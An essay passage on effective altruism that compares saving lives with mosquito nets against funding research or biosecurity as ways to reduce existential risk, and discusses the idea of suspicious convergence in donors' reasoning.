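Someone who mainly wants a solution to an existential threat should ask whether saving lives is a good way to get one. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that the charities it recommends save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 each, saving the million would still cost $5 billion. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in the year to January 2026 and expects that money to save about 86,000 people (*Metrics Report 2025*). At that rate, saving a million would take almost twelve years.

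More than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries each year, so there are plenty of people to save. But the cost of saving each one would rise as more were saved. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 people, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each.

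Suppose, though, that saving a life still costs $5,000, that the million survivors live for another sixty years, and that at any time 30 of every million are researchers, as in some poor countries. They would do 1,800 years of research, and each year of it would cost the donor about $2.8 million. If employing a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the same $5 billion would pay for 25,000 years of research, about fourteen times as much. The donor could also choose the subject, and the work could begin immediately.

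Education would probably also do better than nets. The survivors' 1,800 years of research equal sixty thirty-year careers. A scholarship fund could spend the whole $5 billion, or $83 million per researcher, and still match them by producing sixty researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

The result changes if the survivors have better opportunities. If they became researchers at the world's average rate, they would do about 76,600 years of research, three times as much as the donor could buy directly. Someone would have to pay their salaries, but not necessarily the donor. Some of the people a donor hires would also have done research anyway, perhaps on another important problem. And the person who finds a solution might not be a professional researcher. These points narrow the gap, but their effect would have to be very large to close it in the poorest countries.

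A donor could also pay to reduce a threat without waiting for a discovery. Thorstad examines a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which the world spends $250 billion on preventing biological disasters and cuts the risk of extinction from them by 1 percent of its present size. If smaller sums work in proportion, $5 billion would remove 0.02 percent of the risk. For a threat with a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, that lowers the chance of extinction by 20 in a million. If each addition to the world's researchers also reduces the risk in proportion, saving a million people in a country with few researchers would lower the same risk by only a third of one in a million.

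On the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates, there are 0.005 to 0.02 such disasters a century, so $5 billion would lower the risk by 1 to 4 in a million. Setiya's imaginary choice is therefore close to one a very rich donor might really face. On the two lower estimates, the reduction would be less than 0.03 in a million.

The 1 percent is only an assumption, and nobody can test it the way researchers test mosquito nets. Even testable estimates are often wrong. GiveWell (2017) reports that in 2011 it checked a health programme's published cost-effectiveness figure and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. An error that large would be more than enough to reverse the comparison between nets and biological safety.

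Thorstad adds that reducing a risk may not be such a bargain for future people either. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction from all causes each century, preventing one disaster probably won't give it a very long future. When he allows for this, the cost on the highest estimate of biological risk rises from at most $5 per year of life to between $50 and $200. Nets cost about the same, without counting anything the people they save might discover.

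### Suspicious convergence

Suppose a donor has given to malaria charities for years because she wants to save lives. She then becomes convinced that the distant future matters more than anything else, and concludes that malaria charities are also the best way to improve it. Effective altruists call this suspicious convergence. The usual example is a man who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she cares more about human welfare, he tells her that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

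He could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If two aims were unrelated, the best of a hundred options for one would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of also being the best for the other. Real aims usually overlap a little, since healthy people are better at most things, but the best option for one is still rarely the best for the other. Tennis players who serve fast tend to win more matches, but the player with the fastest serve is not usually the champion. Other things also affect who wins, and someone who trained only for a faster serve would neglect the rest of their game.

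Pointing out that the donor is probably biased doesn't refute her arguments, which might be good even if she went looking for them. But her other choices provide some evidence about what motivates her. If she now cares most about finding a solution, she should want to know which life-saving programmes save the most potential finders, and whether any of them also helps children to stay in school. If she keeps recommending exactly the same charities in the same countries, her new reason probably isn't what guides her.

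One reply is that Setiya offers only two options. With two unrelated aims and two options, the same option will be better for both aims half of the time, so it isn't suspicious to claim that saving the million is better on both counts. This is a good defence in the imaginary case, but a real donor has thousands of options, including research and scholarships.

We may also be so bad at judging what will help the distant future that we do better to aim at something measurable, such as the number of children who survive. People sometimes achieve a goal more reliably by aiming at something related to it. But then we need a reason to pick survival over other measurable outcomes, such as how many children finish secondary school, and supporters of malaria charities seldom give one.

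A better, more modest reply is that someone can fund mosquito nets because they save lives, and treat any discoveries as a bonus. The lives and discoveries together then have to be worth the money, but the nets don't have to be the best way to get discoveries. If a year of research costs $200,000, the 1,800 years of research that a million survivors in a poor country would do are worth $360 million, or about 7 percent of the $5 billion it costs to save them.

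A donor who wanted more research could spend that $360 million on it directly and put the rest into nets. That would produce nearly twice as much research as spending everything on nets, but save 72,000 fewer people. Many donors would still spend everything on nets, and they would then be spending the last $360 million for the sake of the 72,000 people it saves rather than for research.
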